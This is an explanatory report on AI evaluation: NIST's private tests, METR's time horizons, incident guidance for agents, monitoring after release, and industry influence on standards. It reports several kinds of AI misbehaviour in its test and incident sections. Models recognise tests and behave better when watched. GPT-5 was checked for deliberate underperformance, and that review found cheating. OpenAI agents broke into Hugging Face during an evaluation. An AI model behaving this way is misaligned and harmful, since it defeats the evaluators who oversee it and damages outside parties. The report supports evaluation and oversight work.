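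Benchmark creators can put a unique string of characters in the published file so that AI developers can find the file and remove it from their training data. Creators can also write a program that generates new questions, or keep some questions private. NIST chose the last approach for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), the common test it launched in July 2026.

NIST's road map (2026) describes two groups of participants. Data providers supply a dataset nobody else can obtain and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit their models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment, then publishes each model's name, score and uncertainty on a leaderboard. Data providers learn how leading models perform on their own tasks without having to run an evaluation, and model providers can compare their models with others on questions that none of the models has trained on.

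AITE is still very small. It began with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the tests involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they would not help the accountants. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and plans to grow in four phases, but it has given no dates for them. The pace depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part. NIST's *FAQs* warn that a model's results on the current tasks "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks". Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor score can decline to submit its model.

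Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them. Rabanser and colleagues found the faulty grading in τ-bench only because they could examine its tasks. A hidden test also becomes less reliable if developers use it repeatedly. If a developer submitted twenty equally good versions of a model to a test with a standard error of 2 points, and the errors were independent, the highest score would be nearly 4 points too high on average. Limiting the number of submissions or replacing the questions from time to time would reduce this effect.

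### Models that recognise a test

A model can notice that it is being tested even when the questions have been kept secret, for example because the scenario is suspiciously tidy or the company in it has an obviously invented name. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that some models have detected evaluations, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

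The effect could be large. If a model breaks its rules in 5% of ordinary conversations, but recognises 80% of the conversations in a safety test as artificial and behaves perfectly in those, the evaluator would measure a violation rate of only 1%. Discarding the conversations in which the model mentions a test would not help much. If it does so in half of the conversations it recognises, the evaluator would discard 40 of every 100 and find one violation in the remaining 60. That is a rate of 1.7%, still only a third of the true rate.

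A model might also perform badly on purpose to appear less capable than it is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked for this before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), another AI reviewed the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote down while it worked, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions from METR made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

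This is reasonable evidence about one model, which is now old. It depends on the model's written reasoning reflecting what the model is doing, and on the developer answering truthfully. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. NIST has also built AI tools that search the transcripts of agent evaluations for cheating. These tools can find a trick that leaves traces in the transcript, but a model that recognises a test and behaves well, without writing that it has recognised it, may leave none.

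A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. An evaluator could estimate the change by giving the model the same tasks twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. If the model breaks its rules more often in the second version, the evaluator knows that the ordinary test overstates how well the model follows them. If the results match, recognition may make no difference, or the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Evaluators do not yet have a reliable way to tell which explanation is correct.

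### Tests that models outgrow

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the estimated length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time skilled people take to do the task, and the tasks are mostly in software. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can work unattended.

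METR can only find the point at which a model succeeds half the time if it has tasks the model often fails, and it has been running short of them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, acknowledged that relatively few of its tasks were too hard for the latest models. In March, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, described the consequences in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had guessed how long a person would need instead of timing one.

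METR then added harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. It also concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

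One difficulty is the cost of adding new tasks, which *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates for 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists complete every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including task design. At the rate METR reported, the best models would progress from 27-hour tasks to 32-hour tasks in about a month.

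Computers also cannot mark every kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some tests are therefore still hard for models, but tests of judgement need expert judges, who are slow and expensive and may disagree.

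Two re-analyses suggest that METR's trend is more reliable than its individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3, in which case an estimate of 12 hours could correspond to a true value of about 5 or 28 hours.

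*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to examine whether difficulty for AI rises steadily with task length. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

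There is also a dispute over what time horizons show about ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, took OpenAI's and Google's figures for the length of task their models complete 80% of the time inside the companies, and compared them with lengths predicted by converting general capability scores into METR's measure. The predictions were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may come from the conversion, since Naam did not use METR's direct measurements here. But Naam's explanation that real work is messier than benchmark tasks is also plausible.

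A test that a model passes easily still shows that the model can do at least what the test demands, which may be enough for a buyer. But it cannot show that the model is unable to do something dangerous, which a developer has to show if it wants to release the model without safeguards. The developer then has to use a harder test or argue that its safeguards would work even if the model were dangerous.

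### Tests that endanger outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California later sued OpenAI over the attack. Evaluators had long worried that they would miss dangerous behaviour, but here the evaluation itself harmed a third party.

In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. gHale (2026) points out in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the guidance is especially relevant to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. Evaluators often use such models to test for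 dangerous capabilities.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. Misbehavior caused by a hacker tricking an agent does not count, because the agent was following the hacker's instructions. The definition covers physical equipment and financial transactions as well as computer networks. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident but did not.

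Most of the detailed advice concerns preparation. Before an evaluator lets an agent look for weaknesses in a practice network, the agencies advise it to:

- give the agent only the access it needs, and tell it clearly what is out of bounds;
- allow connections only to listed addresses where possible, through a gateway that the evaluator monitors;
- use computing infrastructure once, and limit how agents communicate with each other;
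- build a way to stop the agents quickly;
- assume that the agents will often find and exploit any mistake in the set-up;
- have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them.

The evaluator should also rehearse its response, agree on how to score the severity of an incident and give outsiders a way to report one. During the test, it should monitor for unexpected activity and check that the monitors work. If something goes wrong, it should stop the activity, keep the evidence and verify its containment before starting again. It should coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

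In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed. The agencies ask evaluators to deal with affected parties, but the advice is addressed mainly to the organisation running the test, which is free to ignore it. A company that finds an intruder in its network may not know that the intruder is an AI agent or whose test it escaped from.

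More guidance may follow. In May 2026, two months before the attack, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists further work from the workshop, including an update to the agency's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and a clearer division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users.

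Containment can make a test less informative. An agent that will have internet access in ordinary use may behave differently without it, and a sealed environment may be easier to recognise as a test. An evaluator could build a convincing imitation of the internet, but that costs money and the agent might still notice. For models that can break into real networks, evaluators should accept the loss of realism, since an unrealistic result does much less damage than an attack on someone else's network.

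### What tests before release cannot show

A model can pass every test before release and still cause trouble later, because people use it in ways that nobody tried. For their report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025, which drew about 200 outside experts as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six categories. For the hospital with the AI assistant that drafts discharge letters, these might translate into the following questions:

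- **Functionality:** Are the letters still accurate?
- **Operations:** Is the service available when doctors need it?
- **Human factors:** Do doctors understand the drafts and check them?
- **Security:** Can anyone extract another patient's notes?
- **Compliance:** Does the assistant still meet the law and the hospital's own rules?
- **Large-scale impacts:** Is the assistant good for patients and staff in the long run?

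Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the published papers. Rao and colleagues think this may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. For example, a hospital can buy software that records response times, but it may struggle to find a proven way to measure whether tired doctors have stopped reading the drafts.

Monitoring also depends on the hospital and the vendor sharing information. The assistant's activity logs contain patients' details, and the law or a contract may prevent the hospital from sharing them. Some doctors might use a chatbot on a personal account, which neither organisation would see. As use grows, there may be too many letters for people to check, and a hospital that uses another AI to check them has to evaluate that AI too.

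Someone who notices a problem may still not know whom to tell. One workshop participant asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" Incident databases exist, but they use different criteria and rely heavily on news coverage, so a hospital that quietly corrects a hundred wrong doses may never appear in one.

Tests before release matter most for harms that nobody can undo, because monitoring finds a harm only once it has begun. That may be soon enough for a badly worded letter but far too late for help with building a biological weapon. For common, reversible errors, a hospital may learn more from a month of careful monitoring than from another thousand test questions.

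### Which faults a written standard can fix

A standard can fix faults that arise when evaluators skip, or don't record, steps they already know how to take. These steps include defining the ability being tested, sampling questions properly, reporting uncertainty and disclosing reused data. Bean and colleagues turned their eight recommendations into a checklist, and they want benchmark developers to publish it with each benchmark and explain any item they skipped. The checklist would fit easily into NIST's planned general TEVV standard. A standard could also include the basic precautions for isolating agents, most of which come from ordinary cybersecurity.

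Fixing other faults will require new science. Nobody has a dependable way to tell whether a model has recognised a test without saying so, or to show the upper limit of what a very capable model can do. Keller, Steed and Bergman list as an open question how well pre-release evaluations predict what happens afterwards. If a standards committee prescribed a method for any of these problems now, it would probably choose the wrong one. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow more than 5,000-fold in the 45 months that SC 42 took to produce its overview of AI testing.

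Some faults persist because evaluators lack access to training data. An outsider can avoid contamination by writing new questions, but usually needs the training data to find out whether contamination inflated an old score. Training data can also reveal things that tests miss. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without access to them failed.

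Even when one evaluator has access, others may not be able to check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR listed important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. A standard could require every evaluator to publish such a list, but it could not make a developer hand over the evidence unless a contract or law gave it that force.

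## How companies work with NIST through consortia

NIST can offer companies a contract to share some of what they know through the NIST AI Consortium, but it cannot order developers to hand over evidence. The consortium is a group of about 190 companies, universities, non-profits and public bodies. Its members include the model developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as METR and Apollo Research, which test models.

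### How an organisation joins

A company that wants to influence the TEVV standard through a NIST consortium begins with a letter of interest. NIST says the letter must describe the role the company would play, its expertise, and the products, data or other capabilities it would bring. NIST estimates that completing the letter takes about five minutes. The company should leave out trade secrets because NIST won't treat anything in the letter as confidential.

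Organisations, including foreign ones, can send NIST letters at any time, and NIST expects to review them about twice a year. It screens every applicant under its internal procedures and accepts those with complete letters first-come, first-served. This rule makes favouritism harder but does nothing to balance the membership. If forty software vendors apply before the first patients' group, the rule gives NIST no reason to move the patients' group up.

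Once accepted, the firm signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research with a federal laboratory. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* explain that the CRADA must name everyone who takes part, including anyone who helps only briefly or informally. A statistician hired after signing, for example, can't take part until NIST has returned a signed amendment with the new name.

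Members contribute expertise, models, data, products, computing infrastructure or space for meetings. The testing firm might offer 2,000 chatbot conversations in which its staff have marked every error. Under US law, a federal laboratory can give its CRADA partners staff time and equipment but no money, so the firm pays for its own work. Three employees who each spend a day a month on the consortium would use 36 working days a year, a significant amount of time for a firm of eight but a negligible amount for OpenAI.

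### What the six task groups are for

Members work in task groups. The one most relevant to testing standards is the AI TEVV Zero Draft Task Group. According to NIST, its job is to provide tools for verifying and validating AI systems, and its advice informs the zero draft.

The group's timing gives its members an advantage. NIST expected the consortium to resume in August 2026, after comments on the TEVV outline had closed and before the full draft was out. If the group started on schedule, its members were advising NIST during months when the public had no new text to comment on. NIST has not said how much of the draft the group sees. But a member who heard even a discussion of whether evaluators should disclose their test questions would learn what NIST was considering, and could argue the point before NIST settled the wording. Anyone else could email NIST but would have to guess which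 passages were in doubt.

A consortium is useful because companies can tell NIST things they might not put in a public comment. A developer can explain why publishing certain questions would ruin a test, and a testing firm can describe which records vendors refuse to give it. However, if a developer persuaded NIST to drop a requirement, outsiders would see only a draft without it. NIST could reduce this problem by publishing the consortium's main suggestions alongside the draft, with a sentence on what it did about each.

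The other five groups have these tasks:

- **Annotation for AI Risks & Validity** supports a toolkit for assessing risks and impacts, which NIST will use in its ARIA programme.
- **AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods** identifies gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation and decides which matter most.
- **Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)** works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It looks for ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks, so that intelligence analysts can rely on language models.
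- **AI Documentation Cards** writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and TEVV itself.
- **Chemical and Biological Security**, which existed under the consortium's old name, shares what members learn about measuring and evaluating AI in those fields.

The documentation group's task covers more than the documentation draft NIST released in July 2026, which has templates only for models and datasets. A TEVV card could record who ran a test, how many questions they used and what they left out. Evaluators could start using one long before SC 42 finishes a standard.

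More groups may follow. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the official notice, lists healthcare, law enforcement, energy, agriculture and monitoring after deployment among the areas of interest. It adds that NIST alone will decide which members may join any separate groups on national security.

### How "safety" left the name

The consortium began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. NIST's founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2 November 2023), asked for help with "safe and trustworthy" AI, particularly the most advanced systems. The planned work included guidance on red teaming and benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)* reports that more than 600 organisations had sent letters by mid-January 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina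 Raimondo launched the consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*.

The members, by then more than 290, first met in person that December. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* says they presented findings on a template for voluntarily reporting how an organisation manages the risks of generative AI, ideas for evaluating chemical and biological misuse, and an assessment of safeguards against deliberate misuse. NIST was not accepting new members then, but expected to reopen applications in 2025.

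The Trump administration changed the consortium's direction before renaming it. In early 2025, according to Wired reporting cited in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Smith, who leads a responsible AI initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, called this short-sighted, because a system that works worse for some people is a faulty product whatever one's politics. Smith and colleagues found that ChatGPT's responses to varieties of English other than standard American and British were 25% worse for demeaning content, a problem that an evaluator who tested only standard English would miss.

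On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members, and expanded its scope to include innovation, investment in science that uses AI, and the adoption of American AI. In its notice, NIST (2026) cited a 2020 act on AI research, a 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership, and the administration's AI Action Plan, which recommended using the consortium to develop a measurement science. NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, said the agency wanted to draw on the wider community to expand its measurement work.

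The change also had a political history. The National notes that the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which had set much of the original agenda. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* presents the renaming as another step in the administration's move away from safety.

In 2023, NIST listed 17 kinds of expertise it wanted from consortium members. By October 2026, it had added one, security vulnerabilities, and removed seven: safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red teaming, how people and AI work together, socio-technical methods (which study a system together with the people and organisations around it), and fairness.

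The criticism is accurate about the wording but only partly about the work. The chemical and biological group deals with some of the worst harms expected from AI, and BENGAL covers misinformation and resistance to attack. The losses are greater in fairness and in the study of AI among its users. BENGAL's name still includes "bias", but NIST's description of the group's aims doesn't mention discrimination. A hospital checking whether its assistant writes worse letters for patients with poor English would probably get little help from that group.

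The membership has also shrunk. NIST's list, updated in October 2026, has about 190 entries, roughly a third fewer than at the 2024 meeting. NIST gives no reason. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. Some may have refused, and others may have lost interest or not dealt with the paperwork. Some critics, such as the National Fair Housing Alliance, Black in AI and the World Privacy Forum, are still on the list.

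### What members may say in public

The contract also includes restrictions that affect how independent members can be. One is that individuals cannot join. Organisations are easier to screen than individuals, and easier to hold to a contract if someone leaks confidential data. But the rule excludes independent researchers and people who have recently left an AI company, who may know the most about how the company's tests go wrong and have the least reason to protect it. They can still write to NIST, or set up a company and apply in its name.

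The requirement to name every participant probably has a similar purpose. If a member's unpublished test questions turn up online, NIST needs to know who had seen them. The main drawback is delay, since the testing firm can't ask a colleague who knows about Polish chatbots to help for an afternoon without first naming them.

The amended CRADA places a more serious restriction on what members can say. They may describe the consortium publicly only in a paragraph that NIST wrote, which includes the statement that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". They may repost announcements about its AI work only if NIST published them first. NIST says it will take action against members who go further.

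NIST has reason to control the wording, because a vendor could put "member of the NIST AI Consortium" next to its product's test scores, and a bank might conclude that NIST had checked the scores. The consortium used to be more relaxed about this. NIST published members' own statements about joining on its website, including one from American University's business school, which said it was "thrilled" and wrote at length about safety and ethics.

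But a ban on misleading advertising would have solved that problem. The set paragraph also prevents a member from saying that its task group has stopped meeting or that a large developer dominates the discussion. The public would want to know this about a group that helps write a standard.

Members must also send articles for outside publication, such as opinion pieces, to NIST for clearance. The rule probably applies only to articles about the consortium, since it appears among the questions on publicity, but NIST does not say so. If it applies more broadly, a government agency could review what METR or the Center for Democracy and Technology publishes about AI. NIST also does not say whether the rule covers comment letters on its own drafts. The National Fair Housing Alliance sent a critical letter in 2026, before NIST posted the rule in July.

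Members still publish criticism of AI testing. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which is on the member list, complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that claims about the safety of AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they chose. So NIST either reads its rule narrowly or cleared the article. A cautious lawyer at a smaller organisation might still advise against publishing, and outsiders would not know. NIST could remove the doubt by stating that the rule covers only articles about the consortium's internal work.

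These limits would matter less if NIST reported on the consortium itself. In 2023 it promised that the work would be "open and transparent". FedScoop found in May 2026 that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST had published its short account of the 2024 meeting, but that is much less detailed than minutes. By October 2026 the promise of openness was missing from the page inviting new members, where NIST instead offers members the full list of activities, goals and outcomes. Some secrecy is reasonable, especially for work on biological weapons, but it's hard to see why NIST can't publish a list of the other groups' goals.

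### Bodies that industry runs itself

Companies also write evaluation methods without NIST, through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons. Both are members of the consortium.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The member companies fund it. At the launch, the founders said they would set up its charter, funding and executive board themselves. Only firms that develop the most advanced models can be members, so universities and consumer groups can't join.

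MLCommons has a broader membership that includes chipmakers, cloud companies and academics. Member companies pay dues. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware that began in 2018. Its working groups set the rules of each test. Companies that submit results to MLPerf can inspect one another's submissions before publication.

| | NIST AI Consortium | Frontier Model Forum | MLCommons |
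|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | NIST and each member cover their own costs | Member companies | Largely member companies |
| Who decides on the text or test | NIST | Member companies | Working groups of members |
| What an evaluator can use | NIST's guidelines, though the members' part in them is unclear | Reports on how developers test | Tests with set rules |

Who decides affects how far an outsider can trust the result. A chipmaker in MLCommons would like rules that favor its own chips, but its rivals have a strong reason to oppose such rules and expose any trick. The Forum's members are rivals too, but on some questions they want the same thing. For example, none of them gains from a rule that makes releasing a new model harder for everyone, and nobody in the Forum is paid to argue for one.

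Rivalry between companies is a weaker safeguard when MLCommons tests safety. In 2024 MLCommons released AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots on a five-step scale, from poor to excellent, for how they respond to prompts in twelve hazard categories. Companies that sell chatbots might all prefer a generous definition of "good", much as the Forum's members might all prefer a lenient threshold. MLCommons does at least keep the prompts for official grades private.

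MLCommons has produced the most usable material for an evaluator who needs to test a chatbot soon, because it offers an actual test. The Forum's reports are more useful for designing a study of dangerous capabilities, since its members have experience that few outsiders can get. However, the reports mostly describe common practice among developers, which isn't necessarily good practice. The contribution of NIST's consortium is the hardest to judge. Members presented work in 2024, and NIST has published a good deal of guidance since, but outsiders can't tell which parts came from the members or whether the guidance would have been different without them.

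All three depend on companies whose products are being tested. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and help fund them independently. If the clearinghouse paid the eight-person testing firm, the firm could give a bank's chatbot a bad score without fear of losing the vendor's next contract.

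## What public comments ask for and whose views prevail

Anyone can comment on a NIST draft without joining a consortium, paying a fee or signing a contract, but NIST has few obligations to those who comment.

### What happens to a comment

To comment on a zero draft, you email the address NIST has set up for that draft. NIST says emails and their attachments become part of the public record, so a vendor should leave out test questions it wants to keep secret. NIST may acknowledge significant contributions in the final product. It does not promise to answer comments, explain rejections, or list the changes it made in response.

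US agencies that write binding regulations normally have to respond to significant comments, and a court can set a regulation aside if they don't. NIST has no such duty for voluntary guidance. That is reasonable while the guidance stays voluntary, but a law or contract can later make it binding on people whose objections NIST never answered.

NIST has posted some comments on its website, including one from Hugging Face on a draft of the AI Risk Management Framework. The organisations discussed below also published their letters themselves. Their views may not be typical of everything NIST received, since individuals who sent short comments probably didn't publish them.

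### Four letters on the TEVV outline

The Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to put separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI in an appendix and to draw on the Forum's own technical reports. It also asked NIST to distinguish models from systems and to cover marginal risk. Finally, it asked NIST to separate the tests developers run to find and fix faults while building a system from those used in conformity assessment, which determines whether a product meets a fixed requirement.

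The Forum also wants evaluators to consult experts in fields such as synthetic biology, chemical engineering and cybersecurity. A virologist, for example, might notice that a model's confidently worded laboratory instructions would kill the cells. But the Forum asks for people with formal academic backgrounds as well as practical experience. This could exclude self-taught hackers, who are often good at breaking into networks.

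The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made eight requests. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, made the same eight in more detail and added two of its own. Both letters have the same date, use the phrase "persona-based red teaming" and recommend the same two security resources, so NIST should probably not treat them as two independent opinions.

Both groups wanted red teaming moved from the appendix into the core of the standard. They also asked for "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together. For example, if the attackers got a retailer's assistant to promise a £500 refund, the defenders would add a safeguard and the attackers would try again. Their other requests included more on agents, monitoring after release, checks on where a model came from, and a scale for the severity of faults.

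These requests show that business doesn't always lobby for weaker tests. TechNet wanted red teaming to be a core step for high-risk systems, which would mean more work for some of its members. However, neither group asked for independent evaluators or a minimum result, and both welcomed the flexibility of NIST's approach.

TechNet's own two requests were for more material on automating tests and for a library of standard metrics, from which organisations would choose according to their circumstances. The library would make some results easier to compare, though vendors could still pick metrics that make their systems look good.

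In its September 2025 response, Hugging Face objected to the outline's framing, arguing that evaluation is wider than TEVV and also includes benchmarking, studies of real-world impact, measurement of underlying abilities and exploratory testing for unexpected behaviour. The disagreement is partly about words, because NIST already treats evaluation as the general concept and would count benchmarking as testing. But NIST's definition of evaluation requires criteria set in advance, so it excludes exploratory testing, such as spending an afternoon looking for anything odd in the retailer's assistant.

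Hugging Face also asked for a section on the science of measurement, diverse evaluation teams and help for organisations with little money. It wanted rules for detecting leaked test questions and retiring benchmarks that have become too easy. As evidence, it cited analyses in which about 3% of benchmark questions could be found in public sources, and performance fell by 15% without them. The 15% presumably refers to the affected questions, since removing 3% of the questions could not lower most total scores by that much.

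Like the Forum, Hugging Face recommended its own work. It suggested trying out the standard on platforms such as its own and building on Model Cards, a format its users already know for describing models. People naturally recommend what they know works, but if NIST adopts one organisation's practice, that organisation already complies while others have to change what they do.

All four organisations supported NIST's decision to write a framework, and each wanted something added to it. If NIST put every addition in the core of the standard, a small company testing a spam filter would have to read irrelevant material about virologists and autonomous agents. Putting the additions in an appendix would keep the core short, but evaluators could more easily skip them.

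### The civil-rights letter on benchmarks

A wider range of groups commented on the January 2026 draft of AI 800-2, NIST's guideline on automated benchmarks. The Princeton researchers asked for repeated runs. The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil-rights and civil-society organisations asked NIST to include discrimination in what evaluators measure.

The Alliance had tried NIST's draft by using it to evaluate several language models that recommended homes to buyers. It was looking for racial bias and "steering" (directing people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race). It concluded that choosing what to measure matters most, because an evaluator could follow all the other advice and still not find out whether a model steers buyers by race.

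The signatories want evaluators to check for two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means giving different answers to otherwise identical requests. For example, a model might suggest different areas to two buyers with the same budget because one has a name common among Black Americans. Evaluators can find this by changing only the name in a prompt. Disparate impact means that a rule applied equally to everyone has unequal results. For example, a model that recommends homes near each buyer's current address will send Black and white buyers in a segregated city to different areas. To find this, evaluators have to compare results across groups.

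Staff who read the raw data from the Alliance's trial found invented answers and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The Alliance used another language model as a judge, and it warned that a provider might withdraw such a model, leaving the evaluator unable to repeat the test. The letter gives no figures for how much bias the tested models showed, so it supports the request for better tests more strongly than any conclusion about those models.

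The signatories also asked for stricter evaluation in areas such as housing, lending, employment and health, with results reported separately for each protected group. They used words such as "require" and "mandatory", although NIST guidelines are not binding.

### Requests and later drafts

Until NIST publishes a full TEVV draft, nobody can check how the comments changed the outline, though NIST's other publications cover some of the same subjects.

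| Request | Who made it | What NIST had published by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI | Frontier Model Forum | Drafts on language model benchmarks (January 2026) and human uplift (November 2026) |
| Distinguish models from systems | Frontier Model Forum | Draft documentation templates for models and datasets, but not for systems (July 2026) |
| Cover marginal risk | Frontier Model Forum | The draft on human uplift, a closely related measure |
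| Make red teaming a core step | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet | No full TEVV draft |
| Say more about agents | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet | Draft advice on benchmark settings for agents (January 2026) and guidance on agent incidents (October 2026) |
| Monitor systems after release | U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet | A report on the challenges of monitoring (March 2026) |
| Guard against leaked test questions | Hugging Face | Draft advice on the risk (January 2026) and a common test on private data (July 2026) |
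| Test for discrimination | National Fair Housing Alliance | No revised version of AI 800-2 |

A match between a comment and a later NIST document does not prove that the comment influenced NIST. NIST may already have been planning the document, or it may have heard the same request from its consortium, another agency or dozens of people whose emails are not public. For example, Hugging Face asked for advice on documenting uncertainty, but the outline it was commenting on already covered that, so anyone who compared only its letter with a later draft might wrongly credit Hugging Face.

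Comparing the outline with the next TEVV draft would give better evidence. If the draft contained an unusual proposal that only one commenter had made, and the outline had nothing like it, that commenter probably had some influence. NIST could settle the matter by giving its reasons for the change.

### Who sits on the committees

Members of a standards committee can later change whatever commenters persuade NIST to write. Recent figures on who belongs to SC 42, the international AI committee, are hard to find, but more information is available about JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act.

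The best-known count of participants in JTC 21 comes from *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. It identified 143 people who said they were involved or whom others named as members. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies (together 55%), 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%), and 13 came from civil society (9%).

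CEN and CENELEC publish no membership list, so the Observatory searched mainly on LinkedIn and could not confirm everyone's membership. Consultants have an obvious reason to list their membership more often than civil servants do, because advertising committee work can win them clients. The Observatory, however, saw no reason to expect bias in who listed theirs.

The sample is also incomplete. The European Commission told the Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, puts the number at over 300. If the committee had 300 members, the share working for companies or consultancies could be anywhere from 26% (if none of the members missing from the sample did) to 78% (if all did).

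The European Commission has given two different answers on whether industry holds the majority among the experts. The Observatory quotes it as acknowledging in January 2025 that industry still did. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It relied on a questionnaire that a JTC 21 group had launched in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission did not say in its reply how many members had answered.

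The two counts may differ mainly because they classify consultants differently. If the Observatory had classed its 24 consultants as independents, only 38% of its sample would have represented industry. A consultant may be independent or may work for a technology company, and the committee does not require consultants to disclose their clients, so neither side can show that it has a majority.

National committees matter more when drafts are put to a vote, because national delegations cast the votes. Some of these committees publish lists of their members. The Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society made up 4% of the French committee and 2 of the 89 members of the British one. These figures are more reliable than the LinkedIn count, although the Observatory still had to decide who counted as industry.

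Even an accurate headcount would be a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national committee told the Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Another expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made similar points and all had the same line manager. Both sources were anonymous, so nobody can check how common this is.

Academics have raised similar concerns. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes JTC 21's members as largely from industry and attributes the limited participation of academics and civil society to a lack of resources or awareness. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, research by Yeung and Shaw found that well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit their commercial interests. It is harder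 to show that companies have changed a particular standard.

### Should companies help to write the tests?

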